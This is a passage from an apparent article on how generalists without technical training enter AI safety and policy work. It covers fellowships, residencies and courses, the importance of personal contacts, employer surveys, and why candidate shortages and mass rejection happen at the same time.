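People who want to work on policy have their own fellowships. Zurek found 15 to 20 of them and guesses that several hundred people finish one each year. Most had plenty of applicants, but at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a fellowship for professionals from varied backgrounds. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* lasts three months and pays $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows. All fellows spend the first two weeks in Washington and can work remotely after that. For fellows who have never worked in government, the people they meet there may be as useful as the research.

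The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says its entry routes include three-month fellowships in Britain, a fellowship in Washington and a one-year post as a research scholar. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went on to that year.

GovAI's UK fellowship now has a track for people who don't want research to be their main job. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers among the most sought-after in the field.

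The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation started in summer 2026, is meant for generalists. It brought 27 people to Berkeley for three months to work on practical projects with experienced mentors. One resident was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and worked mostly on recruitment, writing job descriptions and approaching candidates. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field and built a training course for new ones, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*.

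A residency like this can give a generalist a reference, much as a research fellowship does for a scientist. A founder who has had a resident run recruitment for three months can tell another employer how well the resident did it. The first residents finished only recently, so it is too early to know how many will find jobs.

Courses are much easier to get into. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, offers a free 30-hour introduction to AI strategy. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* calls the course a strong signal of motivation to employers. BlueDot was promoting its own course, but leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey described below also recommended its courses more often than any other programme. A course that thousands of people can take won't make an applicant stand out, but it may keep an employer from rejecting them for knowing nothing about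 the subject.

Newcomers often hear that they should also write publicly about AI safety. A freelance web designer who heard this repeatedly doubted that it was a good use of time for someone in, say, operations (*Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, 2026). A reader who hires generalists agreed, and thought the advice should be to "clearly demonstrate success in the thing you are trying to get hired for". The reader added that success is hard to show in some generalist jobs, so an essay about recruiting might be one of the better ways to show skill at recruiting, even though recruiters don't write much.

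The designer tried to demonstrate success directly by spending six months redesigning the events page of one AI safety organisation and the whole website of another. Both projects were unpaid, and the designer treated paid work as a side project during that time. By June 2026 the designer had promising leads but no contract. The designer had also heard of organisations taking advantage of people who are worried about AI and willing to work for free.

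Volunteering can work, particularly when it puts someone in regular contact with a person who hires. In *15 unconventional ways I used my generalist background*, a former school principal who eventually found a full-time job in AI safety lists coaching the director of an AI safety organisation every week as one of the 15. Few beginners have a skill that a director would want help with every week, but someone with 20 years in another profession may well have one.

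Personal contacts seem to be the most reliable way into generalist jobs. *AI safety is maturing*, written by generalists who were trying to enter the field, draws on seven interviews (two with the same person) and one written reply from the employers' side, mostly from governance and field-building organisations. Four participants said they usually hired through a personal connection, and all but one of the others implied it. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the jobs they filled in a year were related to operations.

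Once a candidate for an operations job reaches the work test, the result counts for more than anything else the employer looks for. So the hard part for outsiders is often getting to the test. Eight accounts are a small sample, and people trying to get in have reason to notice obstacles, but Zurek reached the same conclusion about contacts.

### What employers say they want

80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. Several thought that, for jobs outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship may be enough to prepare someone who is talented or has one to three years of relevant experience. For policy jobs, 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* describes one to three years of policy experience as plenty.

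The leaders had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. A person could fit any of these descriptions without technical training. A civil servant in Brussels with two years' experience would fit two of them after learning enough about AI.

This is much more encouraging than the June snapshot, in which the median was four years among the few roles with a stated minimum. The labs also ask for at least five years for most of their policy jobs. One likely reason for the difference is that the leaders were describing what can be enough for a good candidate, whereas employers advertise for what they would prefer. 80,000 Hours also published the results in a newsletter meant to encourage job-seekers, and did not say how many of the 38 held each view.

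The hiring managers BlueDot interviewed wanted people who could lead work with little help and who cared deeply about the risks from AI. They did not insist on years of AI safety experience, because few people have it. A candidate could show independence through a long career or "a few impressive projects". The people in BlueDot's examples have professional experience, even if they are new to the field. A communications lead has managed large budgets, and a policy lead has worked directly with government.

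Both sets of employers may therefore be describing the same kind of person. If a small organisation has nobody to supervise a newcomer, two years of running a project alone are worth more than five years of following instructions. Employers ask for years of experience because years are easy to check on a CV. Someone with two years of good experience could reasonably apply for a job advertised as needing four, as long as the application shows what they did on their own.

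### How shortages and mass rejection can coexist

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 7 people on the employers' side and 18 experienced professionals trying to join the field. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other positions stayed open for months.

Organisations can report a shortage of candidates while many applicants fail to find work, if the same people apply everywhere. Suppose 20 organisations each have one operations job, and the same 300 people apply for all of them, but only ten meet the requirements. Ten organisations hire someone, and the other ten find nobody and report a shortage. The other 290 people have sent 5,800 applications between them without getting a job.

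In the example, employers recognise the ten good candidates, but in practice they may not. One leader interviewed routinely found at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready for the next stage. Most of the finalists that organisation rejected were probably competent, but it had only one job to fill. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. If it had chosen by CV alone, it would have hired the wrong person.

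Some employers also use tests that outsiders are likely to fail for the wrong reasons. Five people involved in hiring described questions about candidates' values that in practice favoured those who had attended the community's events or knew its vocabulary. Someone who has spent ten years in a health ministry and is seriously worried about AI could answer poorly because they haven't learned the usual terms.

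One reader of the article, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees are too rigid. But the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed were struggling to find people with policy experience. These may not be the same employers, but a field short of such people should not dismiss them based on a stereotype.

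Caution makes some vacancies last longer. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Such caution can be sensible for an organisation with little time to correct a mistake, but a good candidate may take another job in the meantime, leaving the post unfilled.

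Applying also takes a lot of time. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one job, they spend 2,000 hours in total. Seven of the 18 professionals could no longer justify the effort, and several others had started their own projects instead. People with savings can keep applying for longer, which partly determines who eventually gets in.

Kairos is trying to reduce the waste with a shared database called Talent Commons. With candidates' consent, organisations add information about people who have applied to them or taken part in their programmes, and other employers can search it. A strong candidate who came second for one job could then hear about the next without starting again. Candidates can see everything on their own profile and leave at any time. The database was still a pilot in 2026. It will be least useful to people who have never got far enough in any programme for someone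 to write something good about them.

Kairos also shows that a field-building employer can create junior jobs quickly when it has money. It raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of funding, grew from three people in January 2026 to 12, and planned to have 18 by the end of the year. Its ten openings included senior posts as well as generalist ones paying $105,000–145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.
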